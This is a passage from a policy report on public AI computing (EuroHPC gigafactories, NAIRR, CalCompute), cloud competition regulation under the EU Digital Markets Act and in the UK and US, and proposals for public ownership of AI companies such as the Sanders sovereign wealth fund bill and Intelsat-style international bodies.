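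The Commission expects the gigafactories and the AI Factories to more than double the Union's AI computing capacity, according to Quartz (2026). Barnett estimates that one gigafactory would be large enough to train a current frontier model. But the site would be shared, so a developer that wanted most of it for several months would have to persuade the consortium, the public authorities or both.

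### An American pilot and a Californian plan

The US National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024 with other federal agencies and a group of companies. Researchers and teachers can apply through NAIRR for time on existing government-funded supercomputers or for credits that companies have donated. More than 400 research teams had received resources by 2025, when the foundation began looking for an organisation to run a permanent operations centre.

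Private donors are important to the pilot but give little by industry standards. Microsoft, for example, promised $20 million in cloud credits. That would rent 1.5 megawatts for a year, or about 1,400 H100-equivalents, at the roughly $13 million a year that OpenAI paid per megawatt in 2025. Researchers' credits probably buy less.

A federal task force proposed something much larger in January 2023, at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years. If NAIRR spent the whole sum on renting computers at OpenAI's price, it could afford:

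$2.6 billion ÷ 6 ÷ $13 million ≈ 33 megawatts

33,000 kW ÷ 1.1 kW ≈ 30,000 H100-equivalents

The full American proposal would thus have been only slightly larger than JUPITER.

The CREATE AI Act would make NAIRR permanent by writing it into law. It was still a bill in January 2026, when the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, published *Unlike Giant Companies, Many Small Businesses Can’t Afford AI Infrastructure* in support of it. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027. Passing it would make NAIRR harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to approve its funding.

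California's scheme, CalCompute, comes from SB 53, a September 2025 law better known for its safety rules for frontier developers. The law provides for a consortium of academics, labour representatives, consumer advocates and technical experts to design a public cloud, preferably within the University of California. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027. Unlike the NAIRR pilot, CalCompute would own and host its platform. But this part of the law takes effect only once the legislature funds it, and the law sets no budget or computing capacity.

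### Research without a company's permission

The best argument for public compute is that it would let people do their work without needing a large company's agreement. CNAS argues that computing costs now shut out researchers, students and small businesses unless they partner with a large company. This makes it harder to study the security and reliability of advanced AI independently, because the potential partners often sell the systems that need studying.

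On EuroHPC's machines, outside reviewers instead decide who gets computing time, under public rules. This is a large change for a university group, even if EuroHPC's share of the world's compute is tiny. A few hundred chips are enough to test open-weight models thoroughly or train small ones, and JUPITER could support dozens of such projects at once. Comparing EuroHPC with the hyperscalers' 14.2 million H100-equivalents therefore helps in judging who could dominate the economy, but not in judging EuroHPC's value to research.

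NAIRR gives researchers less independence where it relies on donated resources. A researcher who studies Microsoft's products using computing credits from Microsoft still depends on the company, and donors can stop contributing.

Public compute could also help people who never apply for it. The 2026 regulation lets the Union give free computing time to European projects that build open frontier models. EuroHPC would choose the projects by competition, and public authorities, scientists and businesses could then use the models. A publicly supported developer of open-weight models would make it less risky for a town to run its own servers. To produce a competitive model, however, a project would also need data and scarce, expensive researchers.

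### Whose customers, and whose chips?

The gigafactories have drawn sharper criticism than the supercomputers. EAIF (2026), a European group that supports the idea of gigafactories, warned in a March letter against letting foreign hyperscalers dominate the consortia or buy up the capacity that public money makes possible. If that happened, the group wrote, Europe would "have invested billions in reinforcing the very dependencies it set out to overcome".

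The tender published four months later addresses only part of this. It requires European control of the lead organisation, but Open Future points out that it also lets hyperscalers be "anchor customers", the large early customers that make a site financially viable. A consortium could therefore meet every condition and still rent most of its machines to Microsoft or Amazon. The hyperscalers could keep operational control of the capacity they rent, and the services they sell from it might be exempt from the site's rules on European sovereignty.

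This is defensible, because a site that costs billions needs customers from its first day and European demand may take years to grow. Cloud companies already rent much of the new data-centre space in Europe for the same reason. Bidders that depend on a few large customers must also present a plan, with dates, for finding others. But the plan may fail, and by then the public will already have promised to buy its share. Capping how much of a site any one customer may rent would protect independence better, but would make the sites harder to finance.

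Open Future also objects that the Union is guessing what kind of computing Europe will need. If European companies mostly want to run modest models cheaply, many smaller sites might serve them better than seven gigafactories. Given the strong demand for chips in 2026, the gigafactories seem unlikely to sit empty, but their users may not be European.

A large part of the money will go to chip designers, whoever the customers are. At $20,000 to $30,000 per H100-equivalent, including servers and networking, 525,000 to 700,000 of them would cost between $10.5 billion and $21 billion. Stan (2026) observes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the chips will be mostly American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm so that bidders can get enough chips. EuroHPC could use its size to bargain, since the 2026 regulation lets it negotiate framework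 contracts for chips on behalf of every site, but seven sites would still be a small order for Nvidia.

Dependence on American chips is less serious than dependence on an American cloud. In the June 2026 shutdown, foreign users immediately lost access to two Anthropic models. By contrast, if the US government stopped chip exports to Europe, the JUPITER supercomputer would keep running, and the shortage would cause problems only as the machines aged.

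### A government as gatekeeper

Public ownership gives officials a new power. The European Union can demand direct use of EuroHPC's machines in emergencies or for its security and defence. The governing board can also set special rules for projects it considers strategic, and these projects need not go through the usual review.

Peer review does not make the allocation of public computing independent of the agency that funds it. In the spring of 2025 the National Science Foundation, which runs the NAIRR pilot, cancelled more than a thousand research grants, many of them for work on diversity or misinformation, after its priorities changed, and it could withdraw computing time in the same way.

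EuroHPC has better protection against this because no single government controls it. The Commission can block a decision but can't take one alone, and a new government in one country could interfere only with that country's share of the computing time. Each host gives the board a yearly audit report and data on how users spent their computing time. The founding regulation requires hosts to give this report only to the board, so publishing it would be an easy improvement.

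A public supplier of computing is much less worrying when it isn't the only supplier. A researcher turned down by either EuroHPC or a cloud company can still try the other. Officials would have real power over AI if they controlled most of the compute, but they control less than 2% as much as the hyperscalers do.

The gigafactories could add to another danger, the race between developers. In its regulation, the Council argues that regions able to build frontier models "will lead in global innovation", which is an argument for joining the race. Seven large sites overseen by public bodies would at least be easy to find and inspect if governments agreed to limit training.

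Most businesses will get little of this computing. Researchers and small firms can use the Union's share for free, but a bank or car maker with ordinary commercial work can only compete for a small paid portion of each supercomputer or rent from a gigafactory at a price the consortium sets. Nearly all of these businesses will keep renting from the large cloud companies for years, and public computing is too small to change those companies' terms.

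## Competition rules for cloud companies

Governments can regulate cloud companies without buying any computers. Antitrust law mostly applies after someone has been harmed and can sue. Sitaraman and Narechania argued for rules that apply in advance, like those for railways and telephones, in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 Vanderbilt University policy brief. They thought cloud computing resembled these utilities because other businesses depend on it and it is expensive to build. Their main proposals were to separate cloud businesses from AI model businesses, require cloud companies to give customers equal access, and make it easier to switch providers.

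### Keeping clouds out of the model business

Structural separation limits the kinds of business a company may run. A US law of 1906, for example, barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. A similar rule for AI would stop a company that rents out computers from also selling models, so Google would have to give up either its cloud business or Gemini.

Banning cloud companies from selling AI models would remove a conflict of interest. Google rents machines to Anthropic, whose models compete with Gemini, and could serve its own researchers first when chips are scarce. A separate cloud company would have no models of its own to favour. Sitaraman and Narechania also think separation is easier to enforce than a duty to be fair, because a regulator only has to check whether the company is in the forbidden business. But the ban would not be enough if cloud companies could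 still own shares in developers. The brief's example is that Microsoft might favour OpenAI, in which it has a stake.

Separation could also raise costs. Google designs chips, data centres and models together, which probably saves it money. Even after separation, the same companies would own the machines and could overcharge every developer equally.

### Equal access and the price of a chip

An equal-access rule would let a cloud company keep its models but require it to serve competing developers on the same terms as its own developers. Sitaraman and Narechania want cloud companies to accept all customers and publish uniform prices. They would put a similar duty on chip designers and manufacturers while chips are scarce.

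Equal prices don't guarantee fair competition. Suppose Google charges both its own AI researchers and an outside developer $2 an hour for a chip, then raises the price to $4 for both. The outside developer is $2 an hour worse off. Google's researchers also pay $2 more, but the money goes to Google's cloud business, so the company as a whole loses nothing. Utility regulators have sometimes dealt with this by setting the price themselves, at a level that gives the owner a reasonable return. That would be hard in AI because each generation of chips changes the cost of computing. The regulator would also still have to decide who gets scarce chips first.

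A duty to serve everyone could also conflict with safety, since a cloud company should be able to refuse a reckless developer. The brief suggests that licences could require cloud companies to "know their customers", as banks must. But a company could then use safety as an excuse to turn away a competitor, so an independent body would need to review refusals.

### Making it cheaper to leave

Interoperability rules require different companies' systems to work together. For example, switching phone companies became much easier once they had to let customers keep their numbers. Similar rules for cloud companies could let a developer train a model with one provider and run it with another.

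Many cloud companies charge customers an egress fee for moving data out. At five cents a gigabyte, a hospital group with a million gigabytes of records would pay $50,000 to move them. Moving a large open-weight model of about 1,000 gigabytes would cost about $50. Egress fees therefore matter much more to organisations with large archives than to a developer moving a finished model. Long contracts, software written for one kind of chip and a shortage of machines elsewhere are more likely to keep a developer from switching providers.

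Of the three tools, governments have made the most progress on switching. From 12 January 2027, the European Union's Data Act will ban all cloud providers from charging customers to switch, according to *Clouded Judgment* (2026), a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, which is sceptical of new rules for cloud companies. Google, Amazon and Microsoft had already dropped or sharply cut egress fees, which customers pay to move their data out, for departing customers in 2024. Researchers at Vanderbilt published a blueprint for regulating the cloud in 2025. None of the main European, British or American cloud inquiries has led to separation.

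### Europe designates Amazon and Microsoft

The European Union's Digital Markets Act puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", large companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. On 18 November 2025 the European Commission opened two investigations into whether Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should count as gatekeeper services, and a third into whether the Act's duties suit cloud computing.

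Companies normally become gatekeepers by passing numerical thresholds. The financial test is a turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or a market value of €75 billion. The service must also have had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years. Amazon and Microsoft pass the financial test, but their cloud services don't meet the user thresholds. Kirkwood (2026) explains in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* that these services are mostly sold to organisations, which makes individual users hard to count.

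The Commission therefore had to prove its case with other evidence, such as the difficulty of switching. It had designated a service this way only once before, Apple's iPad operating system in 2024. In June 2026 it reached the preliminary view that AWS and Azure qualified. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) describes the two companies' AI tools and partnerships as "a decisive factor in cloud procurement" and adds that AWS and Azure appeared to be keeping much of the new demand that AI created.

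The European Commission designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act on 8 December 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, they are the two largest clouds in the Union and have led the market for nearly two decades. It adds that their proprietary technology makes it hard for businesses to leave. Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply. 张 and 张 (2026), in *欧盟将两美企列为首批云计算服务“守门人”企业*, report that the companies could face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated violations.

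Some of the duties suit cloud computing. A gatekeeper may not hinder users from switching between software services offered through its cloud, and it must let them transfer their data continuously and in real time. But Kirkwood notes that few of the other duties were written for clouds. The third investigation should report around May 2027, shortly before the compliance deadline, and could lead to updated duties. ICLE calls this sequence backwards. The criticism is fair for the duties that fit badly, but those on switching and data transfer would be useful whatever the report finds.

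Amazon will challenge the decision in court, according to *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (Foo, 2026). Amazon had argued in *Why applying the DMA to cloud would regulate away EU competitiveness* that a cloud isn't a gateway, because AWS has no relationship with its customers' own customers. Many businesses use AWS only for internal work such as accounting. ICLE makes the same point by comparing the cloud to electricity, which shops need even though the electricity company doesn't stand between them and their customers.

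This is a serious legal argument, because the Commission has decided that some very large services, including Gmail and the social network X, were not important gateways. However, the DMA lists cloud computing by name, and ICLE accepts that clouds are eligible. As a matter of policy, the electricity comparison supports regulating cloud companies, since governments regulate electricity companies partly because everyone depends on them.

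Microsoft objects that the Commission left out Google. Google has about 14% of the worldwide cloud market, compared with 28% for Amazon and 21% for Microsoft. Leaving Google out therefore makes sense for cloud services in general, but less so for AI, because Google owns more AI compute than anyone else.

### British promises and American contracts

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found similar problems but has done less about them. Its *Cloud services market investigation* (2023), which ended in July 2025, found that Amazon and Microsoft each had significant market power. The telecoms regulator Ofcom had earlier put their combined share of the UK market at 70% to 80%. Egress fees and technical barriers discouraged customers from switching providers or using several, and Microsoft's licence terms made some of its software more expensive to run on competing clouds. The inquiry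 group recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", the British equivalent of gatekeeper status.

The CMA's board did not follow that recommendation. In March 2026 it instead accepted promises from both companies to reduce egress fees and improve interoperability, and decided to investigate Microsoft's business software. Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments launches Microsoft investigation* describes the promises as non-binding. The CMA reports that its chair, Doug Gurr, who once ran Amazon's UK business, took no part in the decision.

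Despite the promises, the CMA concluded in October that more could be done to improve customers' choice, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). In November it asked cloud developers how they used login controls and Kubernetes, a program that runs software across many machines. The CMA has also proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software, with a final decision due by February 2027, according to SCL's *CMA launches strategic market status investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem*. Smaller cloud companies also complained that public bodies did not always put contracts out to tender fairly, a problem the government could fix without new powers.

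A January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. In return for their investments, the cloud companies had gained financial stakes and, depending on the partnership, rights to exclusivity or to be consulted on decisions. The developers had to spend a large part of the money on their investor's cloud, so a cloud company could recover much of its investment by selling computing to the developer. FTC staff warned that such partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and could give the cloud company sensitive information about a competitor.

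| | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Microsoft's combined share of the cloud market | Over 50% | 70–80% | Not the focus of the study |
| Switching | Proprietary technology makes it hard | Fees and technical barriers discourage it | Partnerships could make it harder for AI developers |
| AI and exclusive terms | AI partnerships influence which cloud customers choose | Concern about AI built into Microsoft's business software | Some exclusive rights and large spending commitments |
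| Result | Binding duties from June 2027 | Non-binding promises and a separate software case | A report, with no new duties |

### Do large clouds make computing cheaper?

A large cloud company can buy chips in bulk, spread the cost of its software over many customers and keep its machines busy. Critics doubt that these savings fully reach customers. In the Open Markets Institute's *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services*, Max von Thun, who directs the anti-monopoly group's European branch, accuses Amazon and Microsoft of locking customers in and overcharging them.

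ICLE replies that cloud prices have fallen. Economists found that AWS's quality-adjusted prices fell between 2009 and 2016, and fell faster after 2014, when Microsoft and Google had grown large enough to compete. This is good evidence that a few large rivals can hold down one another's prices, but the data end in 2016, before the AI boom. ICLE acknowledges that list prices for some services have changed little since the mid-2010s, and AI chips became more expensive to rent in 2026.

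Amazon's share of the worldwide cloud market fell from about 32% in 2021 to 28% in early 2026, while specialised AI clouds such as CoreWeave grew to about 5%. Yet Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 63% in both 2025 and early 2026. New companies are entering a rapidly growing market but have not yet taken much share from these three.

The strongest argument against heavy regulation is that customers now use several clouds. In a 2026 survey of 753 people who make decisions about cloud computing, 83% ran at least some work on AWS and 79% on Azure, so at least 62% used both (83 + 79 − 100). But many customers put different jobs on different clouds, and moving an established job can still be expensive.

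OpenAI and Anthropic each rent computing power from several cloud companies, and ICLE says most of the leading partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers are not exclusive. This makes it less likely that one cloud company could cripple a leading developer by refusing to serve it. Smaller developers have less bargaining power, so they are less protected.

CSIS's *Brussels vs. Brussels* argues that the Data Act and the DMA conflict on enforcement, timing and data transfer, and that the uncertainty could slow the construction of European clouds. A slowdown would make Europe even more dependent on American companies. Rules that make it easier to switch cloud providers seem worth that risk if the Commission can reconcile the two laws. Separation would need stronger evidence, because it would break up companies that may be more efficient as they are.

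### When competitors agree to slow down

Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less. If several developers agreed to train fewer models or release them later, customers would have fewer products to choose from, whatever the reason for the agreement. American courts have been reluctant to accept safety as a justification. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

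In 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work did not need to wait for one. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, claiming that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

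Public statements alone are weak evidence of an agreement, because each leader might have reached the same view independently. American courts also generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for new laws. A private promise to delay training if competitors did the same would be much riskier. Even if the lawsuit fails, it could discourage useful talks, since cautious lawyers may advise companies to avoid any discussion of timing.

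Under a broad exemption from antitrust law, companies that met to discuss safety could also agree to raise prices, or set a standard that smaller competitors couldn't afford to meet. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption in November 2026, most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify that companies may share test results and warnings about dangerous behaviour, which they can do without agreeing on how much to produce.

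An actual slowdown is harder to arrange this way because its purpose is to limit production. Congress could authorise an agreement for a fixed period, with regulators present at the talks and the terms made public. It could also set the limit itself, which would bind developers that refused to join and require no agreement among competitors.

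## A public stake in AI companies

Competition rules can give customers more choice, but the profits still go to the companies' owners. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, President Trump and OpenAI each suggested that the American public should own part of the AI industry. The most detailed plan is Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), introduced on 18 June. It would put half the shares of every sizeable AI company into a sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund.

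### Income and votes

A share normally gives its owner part of the company's profits and a vote on who sits on its board. A government can get mostly money or mostly control, as recent American deals show. Nvidia and AMD reportedly agreed to share revenue with the government in exchange for permission to export chips, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). That agreement gives the government no votes. When Nippon Steel bought US Steel, the government received a "golden share", which gives it a say in major decisions but no part of the profits.

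The government also paid $8.9 billion for about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. It is now Intel's largest shareholder, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. But under the agreement Intel announced in August 2025, the government has no board seat and must vote with the board on most matters. It therefore gets the full benefit of any rise in the value of its shares but has little control over the company.

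Norway's sovereign wealth fund earns income from companies without controlling them. It invests the country's oil and gas revenue in thousands of foreign companies and may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any of them. It votes at shareholder meetings but can't run a company. Alaska's fund also invests oil revenue in a wide range of assets, and it pays residents a yearly dividend without needing to control an oil company.

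| Arrangement | Income for the public | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD revenue-sharing | Part of certain export sales | None |
| US Steel golden share | None | Say in some major decisions |
| Intel stake | About 10% of dividends and gains | Little, because the government normally votes with the board |
| Norway's fund | Small part of thousands of companies' profits | At most 10% of the votes in each company |
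| Sanders bill | Half of dividends and gains | Half the votes, plus board seats |

Sanders cites the Norwegian and Alaskan funds as precedents. They are good precedents for sharing income, but neither was set up to direct an industry, which is half the purpose of his bill.

### Who would have to pay

The bill covers any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, the hardware inside them, large AI models or advanced robots. A model counts as large if its training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Nvidia, the largest cloud providers, OpenAI and Anthropic would all have to pay.

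The bill would also cover many smaller companies. At the roughly $13 million per megawatt that OpenAI paid in 2025, a cloud company would pass the $200 million threshold by renting out about 15 megawatts of AI machines. A 5-megawatt community data centre would fall well below it. But the bill has no exemption for cooperatives, so a large cooperative that ran AI for its members, as GAD ran banking software, might have to give half its shares to the government.

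Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI operations. Google, for example, would have to separate AI from search advertising. This separation differs from the one Sitaraman and Narechania proposed because the bill treats cloud computing for AI and AI models as the same kind of business. Google's new AI company could therefore keep both Gemini and the machines it rents to Anthropic, in which case the conflict of interest would remain.

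### A tax paid in new shares

The company would pay the tax by issuing new shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, a critique from a centre-right think tank, gives the example of a company with 100 shares. The company can't hand over 50 of them, so it has to create 100 more and give them all to the government, which then holds 100 of 200. Someone who owned 10% now owns 5%. The company loses no cash, because its existing shareholders bear the whole cost.

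The government would receive half of each class of share. This matters because founders often control a company through a special class with extra votes, as Infomaniak's foundation does. A founder with 60% of the votes would be left with 30%.

The bill applies the tax again whenever the company issues more shares, including shares for employees, although Sanders calls it a one-time tax. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion and the fund owns half. If new investors put in $10 billion, the company is worth $210 billion and the fund still owns half, so its stake rises from $100 billion to $105 billion. The new investors will insist on shares worth the $10 billion they paid, so the earlier private shareholders lose $5 billion. AI companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead, since the tax doesn't apply to loans.

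### When half the votes are enough

With exactly 50% of the shares, the fund could block a proposal but not pass one if every other shareholder opposed it. In practice, many shareholders don't vote. If the holders of 80% of the other shares voted, the fund would cast 50 of every 90 votes, or about 56%. The bill would also calculate the penalty for underpaying as if the tax rate were 60%, which could give the fund a majority of all shares.

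The fund would have to put as many people on each company's board as its votes allowed. Where shareholders vote on each seat separately, it could fill every seat. These directors would pursue five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so even if it reduced profits, and shareholders couldn't sue them for it.

The fund's directors would also learn a lot about how each company uses its computing power, which outsiders now have to guess. The public would learn less: the fund would publish its shareholder votes every quarter and report yearly on its directors' work, but the report would leave out the companies' confidential information.

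### Checking the $1,000

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could start by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The second figure follows from the first. The bill sets the yearly payout at 5% of the fund's average market value, minus running costs:

5% × $7 trillion = $350 billion

$350 billion ÷ 340 million people ≈ $1,030 each

Put the other way, paying 340 million people $1,000 costs $340 billion, or 4.9% of $7 trillion.

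The $7 trillion figure is harder to check, because the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* says only that it reflects "current valuations". For a half stake to be worth that much, the companies would have to be worth $14 trillion in total. The Congressional Research Service reports that eight technology companies with large AI businesses, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, make up over 40% of the value of the S&P 500 share index. If the index is worth roughly $60 trillion, those eight are worth about $24 trillion, not counting OpenAI or Anthropic. So $14 trillion is plausible, but only the separated AI businesses would pay the tax, and nobody knows what they would sell for on their own.

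The companies would also probably be worth less once half their votes belonged to directors who could put other goals ahead of profit. If their value fell by a third, the payout would drop to about $690 a person. The fund would own half of each company, so it would bear half of any fall in value. Sanders's office argues that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses, but this is true only in the sense that the government would lose no money it had put in.

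Finding the cash is a bigger problem than the valuation. A company that pays a dividend has to pay it on private shares too, so for the fund to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. That is more than the nearly $600 billion forecasters expected for all AI-related investment in the United States in 2026. Cameron (2026) points out in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that technology companies pay very small dividends because they reinvest their profits, and that 5% is about ten times the usual rate. At 0.5%, the fund would receive $35 billion, or about $100 a person.

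The fund could sell shares instead, although the bill doesn't allow any payout that would require it to. If prices stayed flat and the fund sold 5% of its remaining shares every year, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years. Cameron concludes that the fund can't sustainably provide both the promised money and the promised control. This is right unless the companies become profitable enough to pay far larger dividends, or their share prices rise so fast that the fund needs to sell only a few shares.

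The $1,000 is not guaranteed either. Congress would have to approve each year's spending and could use the money for health care, education or housing instead.

Alaska's dividend was also $1,000 in 2025, but its fund is much larger per resident. The Alaskan fund holds over $89 billion, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, or about $120,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 residents. Sanders's fund would hold about $20,600 per American. Paying everyone $1,000 would therefore take less than 1% of Alaska's fund but almost 5% of Sanders's. Alaska's dividend has also varied a lot, falling from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023.

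### OpenAI and Trump prefer smaller stakes

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" to give every citizen, including those who own no shares, a stake in growth from AI. OpenAI could donate some of its shares to start the fund, according to American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*. The stake under discussion was 5%, according to Abdullahi's *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (2026). Cameron cites a later report that Sam Altman had privately rejected the idea.

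If OpenAI were worth $3 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $150 billion. At the 5% payout rate in Sanders's bill, that would provide $7.5 billion a year, or about $22 a person. If companies worth a combined $14 trillion each gave 5%, the payment would be about $103 a person. A stake this small would bring welcome income but hardly give the public any control, because the fund would be one minority shareholder among many.

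Altman and Sanders discussed the difference in June. Hajdari's *Public ownership of AI* reports that Altman supported public ownership in principle but not a 50% stake, which Sanders's spokesperson said was meant to give the public decision-making power. A company would prefer 5% because it could share some of its wealth and keep running itself.

Trump's plans are much vaguer. In June he spoke of "a partnership with the American public", and in October he told *TIME* that he might take a stake in AI companies as he had in others. The Congressional Research Service found that no details were public as of July. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) describes the stakes under discussion as voluntary. But a company that needs federal contracts, permits and antitrust approval may find them hard to refuse.

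### Objections to government ownership

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the Sanders bill probably unconstitutional. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes, and Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, argue that the transfer is a taking even if the bill calls it a tax. The bill's defenders could answer that Congress has wide powers to tax and that courts seldom treat a tax as a taking. The outcome is hard to predict because no close precedent exists for a federal tax that requires a company to hand over half its shares. A voluntary donation like OpenAI's would avoid this constitutional problem.

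Huddleston and DeHaven also worry about a government that both regulates companies and owns them. A regulator might avoid enforcing a rule that would lower the value of the public's shares, and a procurement office might favor companies the government partly owns. A president might press companies to serve political aims and claim to be protecting the public's investment. Huddleston and DeHaven point out that the government labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to change its product for the Pentagon. As that case shows, the government can put heavy pressure on a company without owning any of it, but ownership would make such pressure harder to resist because the people applying it could also vote on who runs the company.

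Another worry is that investors would put less money into AI. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both nationalisation and "soft" versions of it, such as equity stakes. It argues that officials would end up deciding which companies and technologies to support, and it prefers broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone. A tax on profits would bring in cash directly without giving officials a vote, although companies still losing money would pay nothing.

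The tax on new shares would probably reduce investment, as critics expect. Sanders might accept that, because he wants the public to be able to slow AI down. But his bill would also give the public a financial reason not to slow AI down, since everyone's yearly payment would fall by about $100 if safety rules reduced the companies' value by 10%. Axios makes the same point about Trump's plan, noting that a government that owns shares gains when the companies grow.

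*MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that some critics call a government stake a bailout for AI companies that are losing money. That could be true if the government bought new shares, but Sanders's fund would pay nothing for its shares and couldn't use its money to rescue a failing company.

Supporters answer that the alternative is to leave these decisions to a handful of companies. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that the main issue is whether the public gets a meaningful say in how AI changes work and public debate. They criticise the Trump administration for making its deals with almost no public discussion, but note that by July the Intel stake was worth five times what the government had paid. They also point out that public bodies in Europe own parts of Volkswagen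 and Renault. These examples show that a company can compete while a government owns some of its shares, but they are weaker evidence about what would happen if a government owned half of every large company in an industry.

That raises a problem for competition. The bill forbids the fund to coordinate rival companies, but its directors would pursue the same five goals at all of them. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could distinguish coordination from agreement among directors. Sanders might want every developer to delay a dangerous model at the fund's request, but that might also be the kind of coordination the bill forbids.

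### Could a president control the fund?

The bill would give a single office half the votes in these companies, which now belong to many founders, funds and individuals. A president who controlled the fund would have the largest vote at every big American AI developer, chip designer and data-centre company, and Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to misuse advanced AI to take power.

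A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would run the fund. It would sit inside the Treasury, which is part of the executive branch, but the bill contains several protections against presidential control:

- The president may only nominate people from lists drawn up by the leaders of the Senate and the House, and the Senate must confirm them.
- No more than four members may belong to the same party.
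- Members serve five years, and the president can dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.
- Members may not own shares in AI companies, come from a job at one within the previous two years, or take one for five years afterwards.
- The commission must publish its votes.

The lists protect least when one party controls Congress and the presidency, because the president's allies would then write all of them. The bill doesn't set a minimum number of names, so a leader could submit just one. The party limit would still keep three seats from the president's party, but four of the seven votes are enough to decide, and a member with no party could be just as loyal to the president.

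The courts could strike down the limit on dismissals. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the same protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an agency with a single director. The Trump administration has argued that presidents may also dismiss members of independent commissions at will. If a president could dismiss this commission's members at will, the other protections would be much weaker, since members would know they could lose their jobs over an unwelcome vote.

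The bill also doesn't say how many members must be present for a decision, so it is unclear what would happen if several seats stayed empty. Nor does it stop the fund's directors from getting privileged access to a company's strongest models or passing that access to the White House. This would not appear in the published votes, because giving access to a model doesn't require a shareholder vote.

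Congress could avoid most of these dangers by taking non-voting shares. The fund would receive the same dividends, and the companies' current owners would stay in charge. If Congress wanted some control, it could give the fund a veto over a short list of decisions, such as moving a company abroad or weakening its safety rules. It could require a second body, not appointed by the president, to agree to each veto.

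## International AI institutions on the model of Intelsat and CERN

Sanders's fund would give votes and income only to Americans. An international AI project, in which several countries would jointly build or control advanced AI, could include people in other countries. The most detailed proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful tasks at least as well as skilled people.

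Joining such a project would require sacrifices. A country might have to stop training its own frontier models or let foreign inspectors into its data centres. It would be unwise for a country to join if one member could outvote all the others, or if nobody could check that members were keeping their promises. The country would also want a fair share of the benefits, rules that discouraged members from leaving, and the project's computers kept where no member could easily seize them. Three existing or former bodies met some of these conditions: the satellite organisation Intelsat, the physics laboratory CERN and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

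### Nineteen founders and one majority

Intelsat owned and ran the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, recommends Intelsat as a model because satellites, like AGI, were mainly a commercial technology but also had strategic importance.

The United States could have built the satellite network alone, but President Kennedy's government wanted a victory in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also feared that AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, would build a system that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to set up a global system with other countries, and in August 1964 the first governments signed an interim agreement.

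The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) lists 19 founding countries, each with a quota. The negotiators based the quotas on estimates of future use, drawn from international telephone traffic. They also counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American figure. A member's quota determined its share of the costs, ownership, votes and returns.

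| Founders | Quota and votes | Share of the first $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% | $122 million |
| United Kingdom | 8.4% | $16.8 million |
| France | 6.1% | $12.2 million |
| West Germany | 6.1% | $12.2 million |
| Twelve other European states | 9.9% | $19.8 million |
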